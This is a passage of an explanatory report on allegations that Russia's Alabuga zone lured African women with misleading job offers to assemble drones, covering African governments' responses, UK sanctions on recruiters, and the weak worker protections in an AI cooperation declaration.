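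In November 2026, Fox News and the Ukrainian Center for Security and Cooperation described a network of cultural organisations, company staff and local recruiters operating in eight African countries and Sri Lanka, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia lures African women with fake career programs to build drones* (2026). This newer investigation calls for more caution because a Ukrainian organisation has an obvious interest in the subject, though its account fits the earlier ones.

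Alabuga Start did not answer DW's questions. It told the BBC in 2025 that it didn't deceive anyone and that its website listed all the fields in which participants work. Russian officials have never published a full account of how many foreign women make drones there.

African governments have reacted in different ways:

- In Botswana, Interpol's national bureau began looking into possible human trafficking, according to The Moscow Times (2025).
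- Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania started investigations, GI-TOC's Julia Stanyard told DW.
- South Africa opened an inquiry in August 2025 after influencers had promoted the programme to millions of followers, according to DroneXL's *Russia lured African women to assemble attack drones* (2025).
- Ghana and the Democratic Republic of Congo went the other way. During the Moscow summit, Alabuga signed agreements with both on jobs for their young people in the zone, according to the Tatarstan news agency Tatar-inform.

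The zone also has civilian companies, so these agreements don't prove that young Ghanaians or Congolese will make drones. But by October 2026 both governments had good reason to know about the accusations. In May, Britain sanctioned five recruiters, a man named Michel Guy France Awana Ateba and a company, Enangue Holding, over the programme, according to the UK government's *List of Russia and irregular migration sanctions designations, 5 May 2026* (2026). The British Foreign Office said the recruits came mostly from Cameroon, according to Kiprinform's *Britain sanctions 35 people and entities over migrant recruitment and drone production*.

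Other countries' AI companies have faced milder accusations of this kind. Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook content in Nairobi for the contractor Sama, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in 2022. He too said he had been recruited with a misleading job description and had learned what the job was only after moving abroad for it. He also said the violent material he had to watch had damaged his health. The companies contest his claims. His case is milder because he was not making weapons or working in a target of drone strikes.

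The Alabuga cases do not show how the declaration's training programmes, such as university exchanges and courses for civil servants, will work. Alabuga's drone factory had a reason to mislead teenagers because it was short of workers, but a university teaching civil servants about AI normally has no such reason.

Still, a student who ended up in a factory would get no help from the declaration. Its sentence on local law covers AI developers and suppliers, not employers, and in Tatarstan the local law is Russian. In Sputnik's translation, the governments say that the development of AI should contribute to decent working conditions, but they set no rules for recruiters. Before advertising any course, African education ministries could require a contract that is written in a language the student reads, names the institution and rules out military work. They could also require that students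 keep their passports and hold a paid return ticket.
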